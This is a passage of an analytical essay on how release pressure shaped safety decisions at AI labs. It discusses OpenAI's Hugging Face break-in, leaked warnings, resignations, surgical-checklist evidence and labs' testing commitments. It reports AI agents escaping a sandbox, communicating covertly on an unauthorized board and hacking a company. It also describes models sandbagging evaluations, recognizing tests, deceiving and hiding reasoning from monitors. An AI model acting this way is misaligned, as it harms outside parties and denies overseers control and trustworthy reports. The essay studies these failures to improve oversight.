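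This doesn't show that Astra would sabotage its own evaluation, since the researchers had pushed it to underperform. But according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that evaluators probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed on its own initiative. Transformer reported that Apollo also thought its tests of Astra were of limited use because the model so often recognized them as tests.

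OpenAI's researchers had pushed Astra to underperform, so they knew that it was doing so. An engineer who asks a model to fix a safety test the night before a launch can't be sure whether it is underperforming. If the repaired test is worse than it should be, it will find fewer faults, and the team may take that as good news about the model being tested.

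## How warnings were handled at AI labs under release pressure

The best-documented case of an AI lab failing to act on warnings comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, its staff noticed AI agents doing things nobody had authorized, and in July the agents broke into another company. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months before the break-in, and the executives had answered that testing must move fast to release models on time. That reply is the most direct public evidence that urgency affected a safety decision at an AI lab. Urgency is a less convincing explanation for the warnings that led to no action in May and June.

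### What staff knew before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped the isolated system they were running in and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what its staff had seen by then and what they did about it.

| Date | What staff knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and some agents had reached the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
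| June 27 | Agents in the hacking test were using the board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An intruder had administrator control of a shared software service | Staff took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew of, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
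| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face login credentials | OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible and stopped the tests |

Staff noticed the problem, but escalation failed. A team saw the message board in May, and responders found it again in June and identified the test it came from. Eight days after the June alert, the leaders in charge of the response still didn't know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

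Each observation could have had a fairly harmless explanation. One agent leaving a note is odd, a hacking test might be expected to produce suspicious network traffic, and a compromised software service could be an ordinary intrusion. Together they suggested that agents were cooperating to escape, but this was a real-life hidden profile, and nobody combined the observations.

OpenAI found out about its role in the break-in on July 20, a week after the worst of it and four days after the victim made it public.

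### The emails to executives

In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (article text in Business Standard: *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

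The reporters had seen messages from the exchange, so the evidence for the warning doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the statement that nothing changed comes from the employees, who were not authorized to speak to the press. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

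The executives reportedly treated the schedule as a sufficient answer, as one would expect under an urgency norm, and didn't argue that the monitoring was good enough. But a news article can only summarize an exchange of emails, and the executives may have given other reasons.

The same article contains evidence for a broader explanation, that OpenAI gave security a low priority in general. Outside security researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. Release pressure doesn't easily explain ignoring outside bug reports. A low priority on security might have led the company to ignore both the researchers and its own employees, even with no launch coming up.

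### Urgency among the other causes

OpenAI's own explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), focuses on causes other than release pressure. Besides the models' own misbehavior, these include monitors that were not running on these tests, unknown flaws in the software around the isolated system, and weaknesses in how staff escalated early signs.

Urgency and missing monitors are compatible explanations. The two employees had reportedly asked for monitoring during tests, so if executives refused because of the schedule, urgency is part of the reason the monitors were missing. But the company had also underestimated the model, according to its chief scientist, and the cost of monitoring may also have contributed.

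OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well monitors would have worked at the time, because the company had since used lessons from the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behavior. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. On June 27, a different security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the right test but let the test continue.

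The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the incident can't be explained simply as OpenAI rushing a dangerous model to market. Launch pressure could still have played a part, because the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, did go on sale, and both models were undergoing the same test on the same equipment.

Lack of time is also a weak explanation for the failure to escalate. The team made its observation in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and telling the security leaders would have taken minutes. An urgency norm could have discouraged people from raising something that seemed merely odd, but so could a large company's ordinary habit of leaving problems to other teams. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue, so nobody outside the company can tell which it was.

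It is possible to be more exact about how urgency could affect a decision like the one on June 27. Let p be the chance that an alert leads to a break-in if the test continues, C the cost of a break-in, and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

p > S / C

Suppose stopping a test costs $50,000 in idle machines and lost work, and a break-in would cost $10 million. Staff should then stop the test whenever they think the risk of a break-in is above 0.5%. If a launch is close and they would have to explain a delay to executives, stopping might feel like a $500,000 loss, and the same staff would then stop only above 5%. They would stop the test over an alert with a 2% risk in a quiet month but not in a busy one, even though they had become no less skilled or honest.

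The same example shows why hindsight is a problem. Someone who lets a test continue at a 2% risk will see nothing go wrong 49 times out of 50, and the other time people will ask how she missed it. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge its staff. It wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

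Restarting the hacking tests on July 7 looks more like haste than the other decisions do. Staff had found an intruder with administrator control two days earlier. By July 8 agents were back on the internet through a different flaw from the ones staff had just fixed, so a longer pause would have helped only if OpenAI had spent it looking for more flaws or adding monitors. OpenAI was much more cautious after July 20, when there was an outside victim. It blocked the hacking test entirely and did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to resume.

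Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company asked two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the part of the incident from July 7 to 13. That period begins on the day the tests restarted, so it leaves out what staff did in May, in June and on July 5. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it a few days before it published its report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If those cases go ahead, internal messages may show why staff let the test run.

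### Two resignations

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) until he resigned in May 2024, the month the company released GPT-4o. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Leike complained mainly about a lack of resources at OpenAI, though people often cite his words as evidence that the company was rushing. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to his team, Superalignment, which was working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, Leike wrote that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute" to do its research. A company could deny a research team computing power without rushing any tests. The two problems may share a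 cause, since products about to launch also need computing power, but a later launch date would not by itself have given Leike's team its 20%.

OpenAI dissolved the team and said other groups would take over its work. The company's leaders said they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

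David Robinson's criticism, published in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, is much more directly about speed. He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. "But as the company sprints from one launch to the next," he wrote, it falls short of the care he thinks is needed (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

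Robinson was in a good position to judge this because he saw many launches from the inside and his job was to write down what the tests had found. After three and a half years, he was among the company's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He therefore joined at about the time OpenAI released GPT-4, which had reportedly been tested for six months. Most of his colleagues had probably never worked at that pace, so their own schedule would not have felt rushed to them.

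He also described how OpenAI's safeguards failed again after it had tightened its security. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, a monitor raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. That delay was five times OpenAI's current 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, although the limit covers only the most severe alerts and this one may not have qualified.

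In the same retelling, Robinson says staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. This resembles the capability trap, and it could explain why a company full of people who worry about safety might not fix how it handles alerts.

### Releasing models in order to learn from them

Robinson mainly criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing models in steps and improving its safeguards as problems appear. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster.

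OpenAI defends gradual releases as a safety measure. In 2019 it held back its GPT-2 model because people might misuse it. It later came to think that this caution was disproportionate to the model's abilities, and that powerful AI would arrive as a series of gradually more useful systems rather than in one leap. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and gradual releases also give society time to adapt. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's argument at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

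Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" about GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI's account subtly favors releasing a model unless there is indisputable evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release.

Whether OpenAI or Robinson is right depends partly on how fast the company learns to prevent serious failures and how fast the damage from such a failure grows. Suppose the company learns enough from each generation of models to cut the chance of a serious failure in the next by 30%, while the damage it would do doubles. The expected damage then rises by 40% per generation (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). If the company instead cuts the chance by 60%, the expected damage falls by 20% (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). Nobody has measured either rate. The calculation also assumes that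 the company survives each failure and can learn from it, which Robinson doubts.

Urgency weakens OpenAI's side of the argument because learning takes time. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, followed it with two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. OpenAI needed more than five weeks to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and publish its findings. A company that launches a model every few weeks will often release the next one before it understands what went wrong with the last, unless it stops to find out.

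The break-in does not fit either side's argument well. It happened during an internal test, so holding back a release would not have prevented it, and lessons from ordinary customers might not have either. Nuclear-style procedures, such as requiring a second person to approve the restart on July 7, could have helped. But NASA had many procedures before it lost Challenger and Columbia, and years of schedule pressure had weakened them.

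### How much to trust leavers and unnamed sources

Former employees are reliable sources on what they did and saw, but less reliable on why executives made their decisions. Leike knew how much computing power his own team received, and Robinson knew how his reports were put together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety were "being increasingly marginalized". He also said that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, and that his sense that leaders were consolidating power was a feeling.

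People who leave are also not typical of the staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 20 think it is moving too fast. If a quarter of the worried staff resign in protest and publish their reasons, while the contented ones leave quietly or stay, the public will read five critical essays and no favorable ones. If 80 of the 100 were worried, the public would read 20 critical essays and get the same impression of the staff's mood.

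Not everyone who leaves an AI lab condemns it. When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that most people with the chance to work there should take it, and that safety work there was especially valuable (Brundage, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*). People who stay also have reasons to be cautious about what they say, such as their salaries and shares. Criticism is most convincing when it comes from both groups. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still working there endorsed his concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

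Unnamed sources risk less by being frank, but readers can't judge how much they know. Their accounts are more credible when the reporter has also seen documents, as with the emails at OpenAI. A large number of sources adds less support, because coworkers hear the same rumors, and ten of them may be repeating what one person saw.

None of this testimony shows what share of warnings executives ignored. If OpenAI's executives ignored two security warnings in a year, the two people who raised them could have told the *New York Times* the same story whether executives had acted on 48 others or had received only those two. The second case would be a much worse problem. A warning that leads to a quiet fix rarely becomes news, so only the company can supply that figure, by recording each concern staff raise and what it did about it.

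### Researchers and their managers

By November 2026, the disagreement had spread well beyond a few people who resigned. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described a split over models the companies had built but not released. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

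Two dozen people are a small share of two large companies, and Mills did not report how she found them. Their fears are also only partly about haste. Researchers told her that the most capable models can hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading version of it, and that nobody has found a reliable way to control them. Another month of testing with the same methods would not solve that problem. Urgency matters here mainly because pressure to sell gives a company a reason to release a model before anyone has solved it.

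OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and added that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to do more security work. The spokesperson also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Some researchers have a lot of power over their managers. Companies have offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety to keep them. Curi also reports that employees helped push OpenAI toward working with state lawmakers on regulation. An on-call engineer deciding whether to stop a test probably has much less influence, though her decision may matter more at that moment.

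On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, reportedly safety researchers, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" its work requires. The company may have been right about what they did, but colleagues can't easily check, and some may conclude that it is safer to keep a concern to themselves.

The evidence from other companies is thinner. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, but neither appears to have published a comparable account of who noticed what beforehand and whom they told. One Anthropic researcher told *The New Yorker* that he often wonders if "maybe we should just stop," according to Tech Brew (2026), but his doubt was about the work as a whole, not a particular release. Employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed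 public letters, including a petition for a slower pace that more than 1,000 people backed. These letters show that the signers were worried, but not whether any of them had raised a specific fault with a manager or how the manager responded.

OpenAI may look worse than its rivals partly because more is publicly known about it. It published a detailed report on its own failure, and its employees talk to reporters. A company that investigated less, or whose staff stayed silent, would leave less of a record regardless of how it treated warnings.

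### The launch OpenAI canceled

The best evidence that a warning can stop a launch also comes from OpenAI. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

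This was a real sacrifice, because the launch was only weeks away and the new model would have been much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI wrote that it had also slowed its testing over the summer while it improved security, and that it did not restart its largest training run until August 28, after new safety requirements were in place. These decisions suggest that AI companies do not always put launch dates first.

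The timing was unusual, however. OpenAI canceled the launch two months after admitting to the break-in, while state attorneys general were asking for its documents and its own researchers were publicly criticizing the industry. Releasing a model that had just failed its alignment tests would have been very hard to defend. The company was also giving up only an upgrade, since customers could already use GPT-6 Astra. It might not have made the same choice a year earlier, without that scrutiny and with a rival's model coming out the next week.

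The evidence was also much clearer than it had been in June. The testers of GPT-6.1 Astra could point to low scores on tests the company had designed for this purpose, and those scores reached people who could cancel the launch. The team that saw an agent leaving notes in May had a strange observation but no score to compare with a threshold, and apparently no clear rule about whom to tell. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

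## Protected time, checklists and fixed testing periods

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on tests the company had designed beforehand. A company can make such decisions easier by requiring pauses, setting aside time for careful work, or fixing in advance how long testing lasts and what result stops a release. The best evidence on pauses comes from hospitals, where a surgical checklist seemed to prevent a lot of harm in one trial but had no clear benefit when a Canadian province adopted it. Nobody appears to have measured what a fixed testing period does in an AI lab, and one leading company has withdrawn part of its promise to stop.

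### A pause in the operating room

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared patients before and after the change. Surgical teams went through the list aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient left the room. Before the first cut, everyone gave their name and role and confirmed the patient and the operation. The surgeon then described what might go wrong, and the anesthesia staff and nurses raised their concerns. This should help with the hidden-profile problem, because each person gets a turn to mention what only they know.

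Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist because of these results. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgeries at 101 hospitals shortly before and after each adopted a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
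| Patients before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither study had a comparison group. In the eight-hospital trial, complications fell from about 10% to 7% even excluding one hospital that improved dramatically, but the cause is less clear. At another hospital, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications dropped from 11.6% to 7.0%, so those steps can't explain the drop. The team briefings might, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal ones before, but staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study.

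Haugen and colleagues (2015) found a similar result with a stronger design. They randomized the order in which surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist, and the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

The Ontario result is consistent with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death and up to a tenth in the odds of complications, so the checklist may have helped there. But it rules out a drop in complications close to the 36% that Haynes and colleagues found.

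### Using a checklist or ticking it off

Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, argued that such figures were unlikely to be true, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The eight-hospital trial supports his doubt, because staff there completed all six tracked steps for only 57% of patients, even with a trained data collector working full time at each site.

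Box-ticking alone could explain the difference only if no more than about 28% of Ontario teams were really using the checklist. This assumes that the checklist cuts complications by 36% when a team really uses it and does nothing otherwise, and that complications fell by 10% overall, the most the Ontario data allow. A share that low is possible but rather extreme. The original trial probably overstated the benefit as well, and Ontario's patients had less to gain, since about 60% of them went home the same day.

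Van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied checklist completion more directly at a hospital in Utrecht. When teams completed the whole checklist, patients' odds of dying were less than half those of patients treated before it was introduced. When the checklist was partly completed or missing, patients did no better than before. However, teams are most likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also most likely to die, so the checklist does not explain all of the gap.

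Teams can pause for a safety check even in an emergency. *Surgical checklists*, an article on how people use them in practice, cites a study of emergency surgery in which complications fell by 36% after teams began using a checklist. If surgical teams can make time for this, an AI company can probably do so on the morning of a launch.

Each of the eight hospitals introduced the checklist with a local leader and the support of its administrators, and the researchers showed each one where its own care had fallen short. At three hospitals, the checklist exposed a problem with giving antibiotics on the wards, where delays were common, so they moved this step to the operating room. Across all eight, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%.

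Training alone is not enough, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some kind of special program to introduce the checklist. National rollouts do not always fail, however. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, includes a Scottish study that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery, with no such improvement among other patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety program, which may account for much of the fall.

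A release checklist at an AI company could make people think about safety or become a formality, depending partly on what it asks. "Red teaming complete: yes/no" is easy to tick after one day of red teaming. "What about this model worries you most?" is harder to answer without thinking, especially if each tester has to answer aloud in front of the person who signs off. A company can also check whether its completed checklists have led to extra tests or later launches. If a hundred of them have led to neither, people are probably treating the checklist as a formality.

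### Arguing against a first impression

A pause helps only if people do something useful with it. The doctors in Norman and colleagues' study were no more accurate when told to be careful and thorough, but Sílvia Mamede has had better results with a fixed procedure called deliberate reflection. The doctor writes down her first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were right but that are missing. She then names the diagnoses she would consider if the first were wrong, and repeats the steps for each.

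Mamede and colleagues (2008) found in an experiment with 42 medical residents that reflection improved accuracy on complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. In 2010 they tested whether reflection could correct a specific mistake. Residents first assessed several cases with a diagnosis already attached, which made those diseases easy to think of. They then quickly diagnosed new cases, some of which looked like the earlier diseases but were something else.

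Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalikes, against 2.19 on the other cases. After reflecting on the lookalikes, they scored 2.03, recovering most of the difference. The gain is roughly half a standard deviation, but there were only 18 second-year residents, and their true score after reflection could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.6. First-year residents had not fallen for the lookalikes and gained less from reflection, going from 2.03 to 2.31.

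Reviewing cases again without the procedure seems to help much less. Monteiro and colleagues (2015) let doctors go back over their cases and revise any answer, but the doctors changed few answers and their accuracy barely improved.

Suppose a tester reads a strange transcript and her first impression is that the model misread an instruction. It has misread similar instructions before, which supports her impression, but this mistake happened only when the model seemed to think nobody was checking, which counts against it. If the model simply misread the instruction, clearer wording should fix the problem, but she hasn't tried that. Within a few minutes she has an argument against her first impression and a test to run next.

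The procedure also addresses a specific harm of time pressure, since the doctors who thought they were late came up with fewer diagnoses. But it can't supply knowledge people don't have, so their list of alternatives will leave out any kind of fault that nobody has imagined. It also takes time on every case, including the easy ones where it doesn't help. Because confidence is a poor guide to which cases need the procedure, a company might reserve it for results that would delay the release if real.

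### Quiet time at a software company

Leslie Perlow, who later studied the lecture-notes start-up, spent nine months in the 1990s with a team of 17 software engineers at a large company. They worked long hours and constantly felt behind. In *The Time Famine* (1999), she traced much of this to how they interrupted one another. An engineer who couldn't finish her work during the day stayed late to do it, then interrupted colleagues the next day because she was in a hurry.

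Perlow persuaded the team to try quiet time, which was set hours when nobody was to interrupt anyone else, at first on three mornings a week. When it was working best, about two-thirds of the engineers reported above-average productivity. The team also launched its product on time, which was rare in that division. The productivity figure comes from engineers rating their own work in a single team, with an enthusiastic researcher on site, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit was.

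The team drifted back to its old habits after she left. Quiet time had changed the schedule but not the norm of urgency. Managers had continued to reward people who visibly rescued the project from a crisis, and it is much harder to notice an engineer who prevents one by thinking quietly.

One clear advantage of protected hours for testers is that they don't require a later launch. In Alajaji and colleagues' largest experiment, interrupted doctors took 38% longer over each case. A testing team that loses time in the same way could recover some of it by keeping the launch team out of its chat channel until noon. The person in charge of this arrangement would need the authority to refuse a vice president who wants test results at 10 a.m.

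### Twenty business days

A fixed testing period protects time on a larger scale. The closest thing to an official standard is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that follow it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the part on safety.

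Under the *Safety and Security Chapter*, signers agree to give testing teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their evaluations. The 20 business days mentioned earlier are an example of a suitable period, not a minimum. Signers also agree to give external evaluators adequate time, computing power, staff support and access to the model. A company that allowed only three days would have to argue that this was adequate for the particular risk and method.

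The commitment to use external evaluators has two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is as safe as one the company has already assessed. The company can show this only if the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on the relevant tests, apart from small differences, so few flagship models could qualify. The second applies if the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

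Companies that haven't signed can still be compared with this standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the outside testing of eight companies with it, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on the Commission's list of signers.

Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days. In that time, testers have a 37% chance of finding the fault that takes them 60 days to find on average, compared with 11% in a week. They would still miss it more often than not.

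A minimum period also differs from drug regulators' deadlines, which set the latest day for a decision. If a company may not release before day 28, it gains nothing by finishing early, so testers have less reason to rush. But if the company has already scheduled the launch for day 29, a tester who finds a problem on day 27 faces the same time pressure as she would without the minimum period. A rule that added time after every serious finding or any change to the model would help her more than a longer period with a fixed end.

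Fixed schedules can create the pressure they are supposed to relieve. Anthropic's first policy called for comprehensive assessments every three months. According to the list of past changes in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this pushed teams to test often rather than test more thoroughly and improve their methods. In October 2024, the company switched to assessing a model after every six months of improvements or after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods.

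### What result stops a release

Protecting time for testing is of little use if no result would change the decision. Most of the company policies that METR compared set conditions for halting a release, and eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. The policies usually define the danger in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Microsoft chose descriptions because they are more flexible than numbers, while xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on scores.

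A company that sets a numerical safety limit still has to decide what to do when a result is close to it. Suppose it has promised to hold back any model with a true score above 70 on a test of dangerous skills. A model scores 66, with a standard error of 4, so its true score is probably between 58 and 74. The company will release the model if it holds back only those clearly above 70, but not if it requires models to be clearly below 70, which would take a score of about 62 or less. People under time pressure will be tempted to interpret the promise the first way.

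Companies that sign the EU code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, an error that rushed testing makes more likely. Each company still chooses its own margin.

### When the promise becomes expensive

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company changing its mind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic will pursue regardless of what others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry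 that it does not promise to follow alone. The company will also publish safety goals and grade its own progress, a strategy it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

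The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness, and that some of the old policy's protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels of protection so loosely that it could easily meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. An openly weaker commitment is better than one that sounds strong but requires little, because outsiders can at least see what has changed.

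Anthropic's old policy worked while following it was affordable. In May 2025, the company put stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place, at what it says was a reasonable cost. Where it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the cost would have been much higher, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped development.

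Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies mainly to models that can automate AI research, and it depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if every rival with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. If a rival with poor or unknown protections is close behind, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. Anthropic's firm commitments therefore cover the situations with the least pressure to hurry.

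*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such revisions. Its writer wants people to judge each change on its merits, so that it is "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" without making every change hard. The writer would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if every later change had counted as a betrayal. This is a real drawback of strict commitments, since companies that expect to be held to every word will promise less.

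People make promises in advance partly because they don't trust their own judgment under pressure, and a company with a valuable model waiting will find most reasons for release persuasive. Anthropic's board has to approve each change to its rules, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued four more versions between April and July 2026, three of which changed the wording of a threshold. Some of the other changes strengthened oversight, such as letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review. A waiting period of a few months for any change that loosens the rules would let a company correct its mistakes but prevent it from rewriting a threshold for the model it is about to release.

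### Slowing everyone down

If competition makes these promises hard to keep, slowing all the companies at once would be a more direct remedy. On July 28, 2026, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

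The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. A simple example may help explain why people with so much power over the pace of development would ask the government for help. Suppose two labs each choose whether to wait an extra month for testing or rush. Each gains 12 if both wait and 10 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 14 and the other gains 6. Each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and gain 10 instead of 12. An enforceable agreement would fix this, but only if each lab could check that the other was complying and no third lab stayed outside.

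Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said he and many colleagues supported the effort because it could give everyone "more time and breathing room" to solve problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in before building much more capable systems.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has similarly argued that AI development may need pacing so that society has time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios. By September 12, both Altman and Amodei were calling for slower development, and OpenAI was planning to delay its public share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The delay may matter more to testers than these calls do, because a company about to sell shares has an extra reason to keep launching products.

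Some investors call the talk of a slowdown an attempt at regulatory capture, in which leading companies use government rules to keep out competitors. Others see a threat to open-source models. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was unimpressed by these complaints, but the suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable, because a rule that froze the frontier would benefit the companies already there. Much would depend on whether the rule limited only the most capable models or also burdened smaller developers far from the frontier. The suspicion is less plausible for the ordinary employees who signed, since many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

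A slower industry would not automatically give testers more time. A lab that went from releasing a model every six weeks to every twelve could spend all six extra weeks on training and still leave one week for evaluation. Announcing a slowdown could also set off a rush to release models before it began, much as drug approvals bunch up before the end of the year. A slowdown agreement would therefore need to set a minimum testing time for each model as well as limit how often companies release models.

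## Authority to stop, reporting channels and outside evaluators

More testing time helps only if the person who finds a problem can get somebody to act on it. A company can let staff halt work, give technical decisions to people who aren't responsible for the schedule, train staff to object, protect those who report problems, or bring in outside evaluators. Hospitals have tested some of these remedies in randomized trials, with mostly disappointing results. Nobody appears to have run such a trial in an AI lab.

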